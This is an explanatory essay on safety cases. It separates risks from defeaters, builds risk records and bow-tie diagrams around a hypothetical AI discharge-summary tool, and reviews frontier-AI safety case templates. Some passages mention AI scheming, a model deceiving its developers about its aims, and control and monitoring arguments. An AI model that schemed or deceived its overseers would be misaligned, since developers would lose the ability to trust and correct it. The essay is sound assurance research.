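Published lists of defeaters do not always separate them from risks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tabulates the defeaters of a safety case for advanced AI. One concerns the case's reasoning: an AI may use strategies with no human analogue, so a comparison with human-level ability may understate the risk. Another is that restrictions on the use of AI agents leave a "residual risk" of forbidden use going undetected. By subject matter this is a risk, because it concerns what could happen in the organisation.

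The proposed answer to the undetected use is mitigation, perhaps a monitoring control. This also counts against the remedy test, because the entry could not be a defeater if defeaters called only for better arguments. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise suggest adding a monitor when a confirmed defeater reveals a flaw in the system. The monitor would detect and mask the hazardous condition while the system runs.

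Even a doubt that is only about evidence can have an engineering remedy. If the developer cannot gather enough summaries from wards for older patients, the hospital can have a second pharmacist check the summaries from those wards. This adds no evidence about the tool, but the safety case then relies less on that evidence. More generally, Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers may need to revise a system when either its safety or the confidence in its assessment is too low for the severity of the hazard. Adding a simple, well-tested component that checks the main one can raise both safety and confidence.

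In their other example, engineers build a second version of a component independently and compare the results. This probably makes the system a good deal safer but adds much less confidence, because nobody can assume that the versions fail independently. Suppose the hospital bought two tools, each of which omits a medicine from 1 summary in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would omit a medicine from the same summary about once in a million summaries. If the same badly written notes caused both tools to err, it could happen almost once in 1,000. The hospital would have good reason to expect an improvement but little idea of its size.

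The remedy test also doesn't help when someone has to file the entry, because a reviewer with only a vague doubt does not yet know whether the fix will be a sentence in the argument or a new version of the software.

The form of an entry is easy to check, but authors can write either kind of entry in either form. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording much more than a single statement for each defeater, with fields for its source, its severity or potential impact, its monitoring and mitigation, any residual risks, and the part of the case it affects. These fields cover three of the four parts of a risk record, and the description could hold the fourth. Authors can also write the hazard from a risk record as a single sentence beginning with "Unless".

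The fields mean different things on the card and in a risk record. On the card, severity and potential impact come under the question of why the defeater matters to the validity or credibility of the argument or evidence. In a risk record, the impact falls on people. The nearest published parallel to such a record is the bow tie diagram in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), in which threats lead to a hazard, the hazard leads to undesired consequences, and barriers reduce the danger. A bow tie for the checkers' mistake would have an origin (the checkers had the wrong list) and a mitigation (check again), but no condition of the system to put in the middle. The four-part form therefore separates risks from defeaters only if authors require the hazard to be a real hazard and the impact a real injury, and then the distinction comes from the subject matter rather than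 the form.

How they are closed looks like a more promising way to distinguish risks from defeaters. Few hazards disappear completely, so developers reduce them and somebody accepts the risk that remains. Defeaters, by contrast, are meant to be refuted outright. Bloomfield and colleagues describe them as a "transient phenomenon", active only while people are developing or examining the case.

However, developers who accept a defeater in Assurance 2.0 instead of refuting it must explain why the risk it poses is tolerable, considering its likelihood and impact. Barrett and colleagues similarly assess a defeater by the probability that it will prove correct, its potential effect on the soundness of the argument, and the effort of resolving it. Both approaches apply the conventional risk criteria of likelihood and impact to an argument. Assurance 2.0 also calls an accepted defeater a "residual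 risk", the term safety engineers use for the danger left after mitigation. "Residual doubt" is a better name because it describes what remains when a defeater is accepted.

Once developers accept a defeater, the rules of Assurance 2.0 count it as false, just as if they had refuted it, and the claim above it can count as supported. Accepting a risk leaves the hazard in place. If the hospital sends 20,000 summaries a year and accepts serious harm at a rate of 0.5 in 100,000, it should still expect one seriously harmed patient every ten years. Someone has to monitor that rate for as long as the tool is in use. The closure test therefore identifies a difference in what people must do afterwards, but they cannot use it to sort the entries beforehand, because both risks and defeaters may end up accepted.

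Of the four, only subject matter can serve as a definition, and it must cover the people who use the system. The original wording should therefore be tightened so that a risk is a way in which the system, as people actually use it, could do harm that would make a safety claim false if nobody dealt with it. Every unmitigated risk is still a rebutting defeater under this definition, but the single ward, the checkers' list and the audit are excluded because none of them is a way for the tool to hurt anyone.

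### Safe systems and sound arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to deliver two judgements, one about how safe the system is and one about how confident people can be in that assessment. Either can be bad while the other is good, which is the main reason for keeping separate lists. In the table below, an argument is sound if competent reviewers, knowing everything available at the time, would find no fault with its evidence or reasoning. (Logicians use the word more strictly. A sound argument in their sense has true premises and a conclusion that must follow, so it could never show an unsafe system to be safe.)

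| | Sound argument | Unsound argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe system** | The tool rarely drops a medicine, and a fair test on every ward supports the claim | The tool rarely drops a medicine, but the developer tested it on only one ward |
| **Unsafe system** | The tool drops too many medicines but passed a fair test by luck | The tool drops too many medicines, and the checkers missed them because they used its own list |

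A safe tool with an unsound safety argument has a defeater but no unacceptable risk. Changing the software would not help, because the flaw is in the argument. The defeater causes delay and another round of testing, so patients may wait longer for a tool that would have served them well.

A tool can be unsafe even if the argument for its safety is sound, because the argument is inductive. A tool that omitted medicines from 2 summaries in 1,000, twice the permitted rate, would have a chance of about 0.25% (0.998³⁰⁰⁰) of producing 3,000 summaries with no omissions. Roughly 1 such tool in 400 would pass, and a reviewer looking for a defeater in the test would not find one, but the risk would remain and the tool would omit medicines in use.

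The worst combination is an unsafe tool with an unsound argument, because the flaw in the argument hides the danger. If the checkers had used the pharmacy's records, they would have found the omissions.

Reviewers learn how safe the tool is mostly through the argument. If the argument fails, they cannot tell whether the tool is safe. A defeater can therefore be a good reason for the hospital to refuse the tool, even if it leads to no injuries and the hospital does not believe the tool is dangerous.

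### When the claim leaves someone out

A system can also injure people whom a claim does not cover, even if the claim is true and the argument for it is sound. This is the most serious objection to defining a risk in terms of claims.

Suppose that 2,000 of the hospital's 20,000 summaries a year are for children. The tool works poorly on the way doctors write children's notes, and it omits a medicine from 1 in 200 children's summaries, compared with 1 in 2,000 for adults. That makes ten omissions a year among children and nine among adults. The developer learns this and rewrites the claim to say that, on adult wards, at most 1 summary in 1,000 omits a current medicine. The new claim is true, and the omissions from children's summaries do not threaten it, so by the definition they are no longer a risk. But if the hospital keeps using the tool on its children's wards, ten children a year still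 go home with a medicine missing from their summary, and the conventional risk to them has not changed.

A claim that software meets its requirements can be true even when the requirements omit a deadly hazard, which then lies outside the claim. This has happened in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to an earlier stage, which is meant to ensure that the requirements deal with all the hazards. In the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s fitted with the flight-control software MCAS, that stage had not dealt with a possible fault in a single sensor.

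Narrowing a claim is nevertheless a legitimate repair. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a case whose top claim was that an AI model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reasoning covered only severe harm through scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims, and only when Google DeepMind used the model internally in a particular setting. The reviewers advised the company either to state these limits in the claim or to add arguments about the other routes to harm. Either change would make the argument match its conclusion, but only the added arguments would show whether the other routes are dangerous.

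Developers are not free to choose the top claim, which answers the objection. A safety case is about a stated use in a stated setting, so if the hospital uses the tool for children, the top claim of the hospital's case has to cover children. A claim about adult wards may appear lower down, next to another about children's wards. If the second is missing, a reviewer can raise the defeater that the hospital also uses the tool for children. This defeater forces the developer to widen the claim, as with the electrician's light. The omissions then threaten the claim again, which brings the risk back into the case.

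The hospital could instead match the use to the narrow claim by switching the tool off on children's wards. This counts as a mitigation because it protects children rather than only changing the wording. Like any mitigation, it can fail, for example if a doctor pastes a child's notes into the tool on another ward, or if an adult ward admits a 15-year-old when the children's ward is full. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people put systems to "off-label or imaginative" uses. Barrett and colleagues use the category "contextual doubt" for external factors beyond the developer's control, including a case's assumptions about where people will operate the system. The hospital needs evidence that the restriction works, just as it would for the pharmacist's check.

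The reply succeeds, but it relies on a rule that is not in the definition, which is that someone other than the claim's author must specify the use. Here the hospital specifies it, because it knows on which wards its staff open the tool.

A claim that covers the whole use can still be true when the rate for one group is far above the limit, because the claim limits only the average. The tool omits medicines from 19 of the hospital's 20,000 summaries a year, or 0.95 in 1,000. That meets the original claim's limit of 1 in 1,000, even though the rate for children is five times the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby ask analysts to consider both how risks add up and to whom they apply. For the hospital, that means setting a limit for children's summaries as well as an overall one. If the limit for children is also 1 in 1,000, two omissions a year would be tolerable, and ten would make the claim false.

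## Origin, hazard, impact and mitigation

A risk record describes how a problem in a system could harm people and what is being done about it. The origin is the source of the problem. The hazard is the condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, and the impact is that harm and the people it affects. The mitigation is a measure that makes the hazard less likely or the impact smaller.

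Suppose the developer of the discharge-summary tool discovers that the tool can read only a limited amount of text and cuts off the end of any patient's notes that exceed the limit. The lost pages may be the only ones that mention an anticoagulant, a medicine that prevents blood clots.

| Part | Entry in the risk record | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The tool cuts off long notes before reading them | The tool reads the whole of every patient's notes |
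| Hazard | A draft summary omits an anticoagulant | At most 1 in 1,000 summaries omits a current medicine |
| Impact | The patient stops taking the anticoagulant and has a stroke | The tool causes serious harm at most once in 100,000 summaries |
| Mitigation | A pharmacist checks every summary and, according to the hospital, catches 90% of omissions | The check catches 90% of omissions |

Each part bears on a different claim, so an entry in the wrong place can send people looking for the wrong evidence.

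### Origin

People often write down an origin and call it a hazard. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, lists this as a common mistake. It classes a brake failure, a hydraulic leak and a distracted operator as causes of hazards, and defines a hazard as a state of the whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Analysts who begin with failed components tend to overlook causes in which nothing fails. The cut-off notes are such a cause, because the tool is working as intended.

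The confusion also occurs in real hazard logs. *Transfers of Care (Discharge Summaries and Outpatient Letter Standards) Clinical Safety Report* (2017), from the Professional Record Standards Body, identifies 35 hazards in the letters that hospitals send to family doctors. Hazard 1 is that critical data is absent "as not recorded", for example because a clinician forgot to enter it, so its name already includes a cause. If the invented tool loses an anticoagulant that a doctor did record, critical data is also absent, but the omission doesn't fit under Hazard 1. The name "Critical data absent" would have covered both cases.

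Keeping origins separate also makes it easier to show that one origin can lead to several hazards. Cutting off the notes could remove an allergy or a planned blood test as well as a medicine. One hazard can also have several origins. The tool might omit an anticoagulant because it does not recognise a brand name, even after reading every page. So even if the developer raises the text limit and proves that the tool now reads all the notes, the claim about omissions still needs its own evidence.

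### Hazard

The hazard is easy to confuse with the impact, because the omission matters only if it can hurt someone. Leveson and Thomas separate the two by what the designers can control. The designers of a nuclear power plant have some control over a release of radioactive material, but none over the wind that carries it towards a city. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths in the city are the impact, which Leveson and Thomas call a loss. Similarly, the developer of the tool can influence what a summary contains but has little control over whether the family doctor notices a gap.

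A hazard must lead to harm in the worst circumstances, but it need not do so every time. It must also be something people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas point out that "aircraft in flight" could lead to a crash, but if it counted as a hazard, there would be no reason to build aircraft.

*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024), a framework for automated driving, adds the idea of a hazardous event, which is a hazard occurring in a particular scenario. For the tool, one such event would be omitting an anticoagulant from the summary of a patient with an irregular heartbeat whose family doctor renews prescriptions straight from it. The hazard would be the same for a patient whose daughter keeps a list of all the tablets, but the probability of a stroke would be lower because she could notice the omission.

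How finely to divide hazards is partly a matter of convenience. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten for the whole system, which analysts can then refine into sub-hazards. PRSB's 35 would be too many by that standard. For the invented tool, "a summary omits a current medicine" could be the system-level hazard and "a summary omits an anticoagulant" a sub-hazard. The sub-hazard deserves its own record because omitting an anticoagulant can do much more harm than omitting a skin cream.

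Leveson and Thomas also give a simple way to turn a hazard into a requirement: invert it. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the requirement is that they keep a minimum distance apart. Inverting the omission gives the requirement "every summary lists every current medicine". No sample of summaries could prove that this always holds, so the developer's claim allows 1 exception in 1,000.

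### Impact

Entries under impact often name an event that could harm someone without naming the harm. For example, PRSB gives the potential clinical impact of missing data as incorrect treatment or advice. Incorrect treatment might cause anything from itchy skin to a stroke, so the entry doesn't show how serious the hazard is or whether it threatens a claim about serious harm.

One hazard can also have many impacts, so assessors have to choose which to record. In the safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers shared patient records, assessors chose the combination of severity and likelihood that gave the highest score. If two combinations tied, they generally recorded the less severe one. They recognised that missing information might lead to a death, but thought this very unlikely.

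That is a reasonable way to rank hazards for attention, but it does not suit a claim about serious harm. Many patients who miss some doses of an anticoagulant will come to no harm. A record that gave only this outcome, or a minor one, would leave out strokes, for which the top claim states a limit. The developer should therefore record the stroke even if it is not the most likely result.

### Mitigation

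A mitigation is itself a claim, and it can be false. For example, if the mitigation is "A pharmacist checks every summary and catches 90% of omissions" and this is not true, patients have less protection than the record indicates.

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) divides the claim that a countermeasure works into three smaller claims: that the developer has identified the right requirement, has implemented it, and has verified the result. In the paper's example, the controller of a train door might miscalculate the door's position. The requirement is that the controller detect inconsistent data, so the engineers build in fault detection and then verify it. Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of their pattern with 18 master's students in six groups, and four of the groups could apply it directly.

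The requirement for the pharmacist's check might be to compare every summary with a medicine list that the tool did not produce. Rotas and signatures would show that the hospital has implemented this, but the hospital can verify that pharmacists notice omissions only by measuring how many they catch. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual* likewise calls for verifying or auditing mitigations to make sure they are effective.

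PRSB was unusually strict about untested mitigations. It added headings and fields to stop critical data going missing, but still rated every risk in its report "significant" because nobody had done any clinical safety testing. It expected software developers and hospitals to reduce the likelihood to "low", or at least to a level no worse than human transcription. This seems the right default, because an untested design should not lower a risk rating further than the evidence supports.

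The same question has come up about a real AI tool that drafts discharge summaries. The tool is live at two NHS trusts in London, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026). Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) describes a meeting at which members of an NHS scrutiny group worried that the tool might lose clinically relevant information. The team responsible said it had built in several validation steps, and the British Medical Association heard that a human would have to sign off each summary. Neither answer shows how well these mitigations work. The Royal College of GPs has asked for an independent evaluation that includes high-pressure environments. These settings matter because sign-off depends on careful reading, and a busy doctor may come to trust the tool and stop reading carefully.

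### From 50 omissions to 5

Suppose that several hospitals adopt the invented tool and together send 50,000 summaries a year. If it omits medicines exactly as often as the claim allows, and the pharmacists catch 90% of the omissions:

- 50,000 × 1/1,000 = 50 omissions arise each year
- 50 × 0.9 = 45 are caught by pharmacists
- 50 − 45 = 5 get through

If, as before, 1 in 20 uncaught omissions leads to serious harm, the hospitals should expect one seriously harmed patient every four years, which is within the top claim's limit of one every two years. Without the check, they should expect five every two years.

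These figures cover all medicines. If 1 in 10 omitted medicines is an anticoagulant, the hazard in the table accounts for 5 of the 50 omissions, and one of those gets through every two years. Treating all 50 as missing anticoagulants would overestimate that hazard tenfold.

The top claim requires the pharmacists to catch only 40 of the 50 omissions a year, or 80%, because ten uncaught omissions would still keep serious harm within the limit. A catch rate of 80% is also much easier to support with evidence than 90%. The hospitals could delete medicines from 100 test summaries and count how many deletions the pharmacists notice, whereas the tool would take two years to produce 100 omissions. If the pharmacists miss no more than 13, the hospitals can claim a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Pharmacists who catch 90% would pass this test about 88% of the time. They would pass an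 equally strict test of "at least 90%" no more than 5% of the time, however many summaries it used, because their true rate is right at the threshold. The developer would therefore do better to claim 80%, even if it expects 90%.

*Improving Accuracy of Discharge Summary Medication Lists* compared errors in real discharge summaries before and after an intervention. Omitted medicines fell by 91%, from 127 to 11, while all other medication errors together fell by only 25%, from 171 to 128. A measure that works well against one hazard may therefore do much less against another, which is a good reason to link each mitigation to a particular hazard. The study counted the errors that remained, not the share a checker caught, and other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the reductions.

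Random assignment helps with that problem. *Reducing medication errors in hospital discharge summaries* randomly assigned two hospital subunits to have pharmacists complete the medication plans in their summaries, while medical officers wrote the summaries as usual in two others. An independent assessor then looked for errors, including omitted drugs, but was not blinded to who had written each summary, which could have influenced the count. Because the pharmacists wrote the plans themselves, a trial of this design cannot show how many omissions they would catch in a draft written by software.

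A mitigation can also create a new hazard. A pharmacist may find a medicine in an old record and restore it to the summary, not knowing that the doctor had stopped it on purpose. If this happened in 1 summary in 10,000, it would add five wrong summaries a year, as many as the omissions that get through. Salem and colleagues distinguish the risk that remains when a safety measure fails to work from the new risk it creates when it does the wrong thing. The restored medicine needs a separate risk record, with the pharmacist's check as its origin.

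### The same risk as a bow tie

The four parts closely resemble the threats, hazard, consequences and barriers of a bow tie diagram. Users of AdvoCATE, a software tool for building safety cases, draw such diagrams and call the hazard the "top event". In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai draw one for an aircraft that steers itself along the ground, partly by using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors.

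| Risk record | Bow tie | Taxiing aircraft | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Threat | Something obscures the runway markings | The tool cuts off long notes |
| Hazard | Top event | The aircraft strays too far from the centreline | A draft omits an anticoagulant |
| Impact | Consequence | The aircraft runs off the side of the runway | The patient has a stroke |
| Mitigation | Barriers | Switching off the neural network's position estimates; emergency braking | A warning that the notes are too long; the pharmacist's check |

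A bow tie does not correspond exactly to a risk record. A consequence in a bow tie may still be one step short of an impact, since an aircraft can leave the runway without hurting anyone. A bow tie can also show many threats and consequences around one top event, while a risk record follows a single path. For example, cut-off notes and unfamiliar brand names would be two threats in one diagram but need two risk records with the same hazard.

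The diagram also shows whether each barrier acts before the top event (prevention) or after it (recovery). A warning that the notes are too long is a prevention barrier, because a doctor can act on it before the tool writes the draft. The pharmacist's check is a recovery barrier, because by then the draft already lacks the anticoagulant. If the top event were an incomplete summary leaving the hospital, the check would be a prevention barrier. The word "mitigation" covers both types, so a record can list several measures without showing that they all act at the same point.

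A bow tie diagram makes such gaps easier to see. Once a summary has left the hospital, the patient's copy might help someone notice the missing medicine. England's patient safety investigation body, HSSIB (2025), found that patients do not always receive a copy, which removes a backup for care providers who need the information. If the patient had no copy, the diagram would show an empty space between the pharmacist and the stroke.

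Denney and Pai turn the diagram into an argument by working backwards from the consequences. The risk of each consequence is acceptable because its causes are under control. The causes are under control because the barriers are operational and effective and the causes are as rare as the developer assumed. Every barrier, like the pharmacist's check, therefore needs a claim and evidence. Denney and Pai define a barrier's "integrity" as the probability that it does its job. In their illustrative figures, the neural network switched off correctly in 24 of 32 flight tests, giving this barrier an integrity of 0.75.

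### What the four parts leave out

The four parts explain how harm could happen but not how often. A record also needs the likelihood, because a risk, as defined earlier, has to be capable of making a claim false. If the record describes only the path to a stroke, nobody can tell whether the missing anticoagulant could breach a limit of 1 in 100,000.

Recording only a broad risk category may not be enough either, because it can hide a change in probability. Denney and Pai grade consequences on a five-by-five grid of severity and probability. In their example, barriers lower the grade of a runway overrun from 4A, a medium risk, to 4D, a low one, by reducing its probability but not its severity. Operators then relax one barrier to get aircraft off the runway faster, and it fails 4 times in 10. The estimated probability of an overrun rises by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the grade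 remains 4D.

Likelihood depends in turn on exposure, which is how often the system is in a situation where the hazard can arise. Salem and colleagues note that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, classifies hazardous events by severity, exposure and controllability (how well the people involved can avert the harm). For the invented tool, suppose that cut-off notes cause all the omissions, 1 patient in 25 has notes over the limit, and the tool omits a medicine from 1 in 40 of those patients' summaries. The overall rate is then 1/25 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,000. On a ward where half the patients have notes over the limit, the rate would be 1 in 80, but the four-part record would be the same for both wards.

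The hazard log for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* has twelve fields, including the hazard, its possible causes, its clinical impact, the proposed mitigations, ratings before and after mitigation, the hazard's status and the owner of the residual risk. Recording the owner matters because different organisations may control different parts of a risk. For example, the developer can raise the tool's text limit, but only the hospital can assign pharmacists to check summaries. PRSB judged that 12 of its 35 hazards were for whoever implemented its standards to handle, and a record without an owner would not show who that is. *Defeater Cards* has fields for the reviewers' expertise and for the event that triggers a doubt, which would also be useful in a risk record.

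People disagree about the baseline for measuring residual risk, even though it looks like the easiest gap to fill. NHS England's hazard log template includes "existing controls" and an "initial clinical risk". *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, reports that organisations interpret these terms very differently. Safehand points out that a new control eventually becomes an existing one, which would seem to lower the initial risk rather than the residual risk. Safehand counts only safeguards already present in the clinical environment, such as professional training and common procedures, as existing controls.

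In the worked example, the initial risk depends on whether pharmacists already checked summaries before the tool arrived. If they did, the initial risk is 5 uncaught omissions a year. If the hospitals introduced the check for the tool, the initial risk is 50 and the residual risk is 5. Patients face the same danger in both cases, but someone who entered 5 as the initial risk and then listed the check as a new mitigation would count the check twice and get a residual risk of one omission every two years. Assessors should therefore state which controls each rating assumes.

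### Threats in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card

AI developers often describe dangers and safeguards in running text rather than in a hazard log. In work for the 2026 workshop on model-driven requirements engineering (MoDRE), Khuu and colleagues tried to recover the structure of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a document of about 60 pages from August 2025. They describe claims in the card in terms of a threat, an effort to mitigate it and an outcome, rather than using the four parts of origin, hazard, impact and mitigation.

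Two annotators, one with expertise in AI safety and one in machine learning, collected the claims. They compared their findings in meetings with a third expert, in requirements and safety-critical systems, over about ten hours in three weeks. The annotators worked out which requirement each claim seemed meant to satisfy, and all three experts merged and reworded the results. They ended up with 74 claims and 22 requirements.

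In one example, the threat is that the model leaks personal information, the effort is better data filtering, and the outcome is better performance than earlier models. In a risk record, the leak would be the hazard and the filtering would be the mitigation. The outcome is evidence that the mitigation works, but none of the record's four parts is specifically for evidence. The example also lacks an origin, such as personal details in the training data, and an impact, such as who would suffer from a leak. "Better than earlier models" sets no limit on how often leaks may happen, so the model could meet this standard and still leak more than people would accept.

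Khuu and colleagues examined in much more detail the danger that GPT-5 might help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. The corresponding requirement is that the model have little or no such capability and perform no better in this area than its predecessors. Of the 74 claims, 29 concern this danger, while only one concerns fairness. They drew the reasoning as a justification diagram, a format related to Toulmin's scheme, in which evidence supports strategies, which support conclusions.

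OpenAI discusses chemical and biological dangers together, but the diagram has a separate branch for each. The chemical branch rests on one assessment against a threshold and on the claim that OpenAI's safeguards work. The biological branch relies on the same safeguards but has three further strategies, which concern how much the model would help someone with biological work. Half of all the evidence in the diagram supports the claim about safeguards. If the safeguards failed, both branches would lose support, and the chemical one would have little left. The main benefit of drawing the links is that they show this shared dependence, which a reader of two separate risk records might miss.

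Some of OpenAI's measures are too vague to support any claim. One requirement is that GPT-5 include continuing research into emotional dependence and other signs of psychological distress among users. Khuu and colleagues object that this describes an intention rather than anything measurable about the system, and they found no direct evidence for it in the card. If a risk record listed it as a mitigation, nobody could verify it.

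The study covers a single system card, so its counts do not carry over to other models or companies, although Khuu and colleagues say their findings agree with their earlier work on three other cards. The annotators may have missed claims, and they had to interpret terms that OpenAI left undefined. They have not yet interviewed the card's writers to check whether the writers agree with the 22 requirements. A more important limitation for finding risks is that the annotators derived every requirement from a claim in the card, so they could find dangers that OpenAI had addressed poorly but not those it had never mentioned.

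## Where risks and defeaters are recorded

A safety case arranged by risk has three layers. The top layer is the claim that the system is acceptably safe. The second layer has a claim for each risk that it is acceptable, and the third has claims about the mitigations, with evidence that they work. For the discharge-summary tool, the top claim is that it causes serious harm at most once in 100,000 summaries. The second layer would include one claim about omitted medicines and another about wrong doses. The claim about omitted medicines depends on a third-layer claim that pharmacists catch at least 80% of omissions, and the evidence for that is the test with 100 deliberately incomplete summaries.

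Risk records can stay outside the diagram. In an example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), the argument covers three hazards, H1 to H3, and a context element points to the hazard log that describes them. The claim about H1 is only that its risk is not intolerable, so a reader who wants to know what causes H1 or whom it could hurt has to open the log. Authors agree much less about where to record defeaters.

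### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety case template for frontier AI* in 2024, when they worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. It applies the layout to the danger that an AI model will help people carry out cyberattacks. The argument is one of "inability": the model could not give dangerous help even if it had no safeguards. The claims become more specific in six steps:

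1. The AI system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk in each domain, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. The template develops only the first.
3. Within the cyber domain, it poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks or through novel ones.
4. For conventional attacks, it poses no unacceptable risk under any of several "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target.
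5. For each risk model, it performs below a set threshold on tasks that stand in for the real attack.
6. The test results show this, and the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

In one risk model, the AI helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The stand-in tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find text hidden in a computer system.

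Most of the lower claims therefore concern what the model cannot do, where other cases have mitigations. Novel attacks are the exception, because developers cannot test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, the developer relies on monitoring and on procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. An inability argument works only while the model fails the tests. Once the model passes them, the developer needs to argue that the existing safeguards prevent the harm, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. Mitigations then fill the bottom layer in every branch.

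The same diagram contains defeaters of different kinds. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly, which is a doubt about the evidence. Another is that a novel attack could cause harm before the developer notices and responds. This is a risk by subject matter, since it describes a way for the system to hurt people, but it has the same shape and kind of label in the diagram as the first.

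Feakins and colleagues object that the template's claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They are right that something is missing, because a monitoring plan and an emergency procedure do not explain why the model poses "no risk" of a novel attack. Barrett and colleagues had already tried to supply the missing steps, and their seven-day example comes from this branch. In their hypothetical version, the developer takes the model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack, and no such attack does more than $1 billion of damage in seven days, because none has done so before. Readers can now question each step and see that "no risk" was too strong, since the argument allows for up to $1 billion of damage.

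Feakins and colleagues also think it a mistake to justify a release mainly by testing the finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one part of that process. The top goal in their example, drawn in GSN, is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The next level lists two hazardous events: the model deceives its developers about its aims, or it helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. Each event has controls beneath it that apply during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is closer to the three-layer layout than the 2024 template, because both branches end in mitigations.

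*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives the newest example, a safety case for a coding agent. Its top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The case is unfinished and does not yet argue that the agent is safe to deploy. Goemans and colleagues had avoided a number in their own top claim because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. But without a number, a developer has no limit to compare with the sum of the risks.

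### Is the list of risks complete?

The template first breaks the whole system down into separate domains. This step has a side claim that the developer has identified every major risk domain and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. If either assumption is false, the top claim can be false even if every claim about an individual risk is true.

Almost every level of the safety case depends on an assumption of completeness. It assumes that the developer has chosen the right risk models, the right ways of running the tests and the right list of reasons why a model might underperform on those tests. Goemans and colleagues leave some of these claims as assumptions without evidence, and they call this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for safety cases about advanced AI.

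The cyber template does make one list complete by definition, because it divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel, and "novel" covers whatever is not conventional. The hospital could likewise divide errors into omitted medicines and all other errors. Nobody could then forget a category, but somebody would still have to support a claim about "all other errors" without knowing what they are. The cyber template relies on monitoring to support its claim about novel attacks.

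A developer can also test the easiest risk models first. The reasoning is that an AI that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, so the developer need not list every harder attack. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that attacks form a single scale of difficulty. A model that cannot turn a beginner into an apprentice might still let an expert attack a hundred targets instead of ten. Goemans and colleagues name larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further research.

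Engineers in older industries use two kinds of evidence to argue that a hazard list is complete. In another example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, the list includes the hazards of the system's earlier version, and engineers have systematically searched for hazards in the current one. The earlier hazards are enough for a preliminary list, but only the search can justify confidence that nothing is missing. A new kind of AI model has little history to draw on, so confidence that its hazard list is complete depends almost entirely on the search.

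The safety case is also a poor tool for that search. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that a safety case is structured as an argument, while a risk model follows a chain of events from cause to harm. Looking for defeaters can expose some missing scenarios, but the paper recommends building the risk model separately and using its results as an input to the safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, and that relying on them may create a false sense of safety because current methods struggle to list AI hazards fully. This warning applies to any method that starts from a list of hazards, but a safety case at least has a place where the developer must claim that the list is complete, and a reviewer can challenge that claim.

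### Do acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total?

Suppose that a system has twenty risks, that each has a 1% chance of leading to an accident in a year, and that a regulator considers 1% acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leads to an accident is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.818 = 0.182

The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 18%. A top claim with the same 1% limit is false even though every claim in the second layer is true.

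The chance of at least one accident in a year can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the accidents are independent. For twenty accidents with a 1% chance each, that limit is 20%. The chance reaches 20% if no two accidents can happen in the same year. It falls to 1% if a single cause triggers all twenty together, but that is then the chance of twenty accidents at once. A developer who does not know how the risks are related can therefore keep the chance of at least one accident below 1% by holding each of the twenty below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

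A limit that applies only to single risks also gives people a reason to divide them. Without the pharmacist's check, omitted medicines cause serious harm 5 times in 100,000 summaries, which is five times the limit. If the developer split this risk by type of medicine into ten, each might cause harm only 0.5 times in 100,000, and all ten would pass even though patients would be no safer. Preventing this requires a limit on the total risk.

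Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and that any method of combining them is "often absent or left implicit". Older industries have several methods, the simplest being a weighted sum, while more elaborate ones allow for risks that affect each other. Under the principle of "globally at least equivalent", a developer may accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. These methods are hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, whose possible harms range from financial loss to deaths and discrimination, because adding such harms together requires someone to decide how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another.

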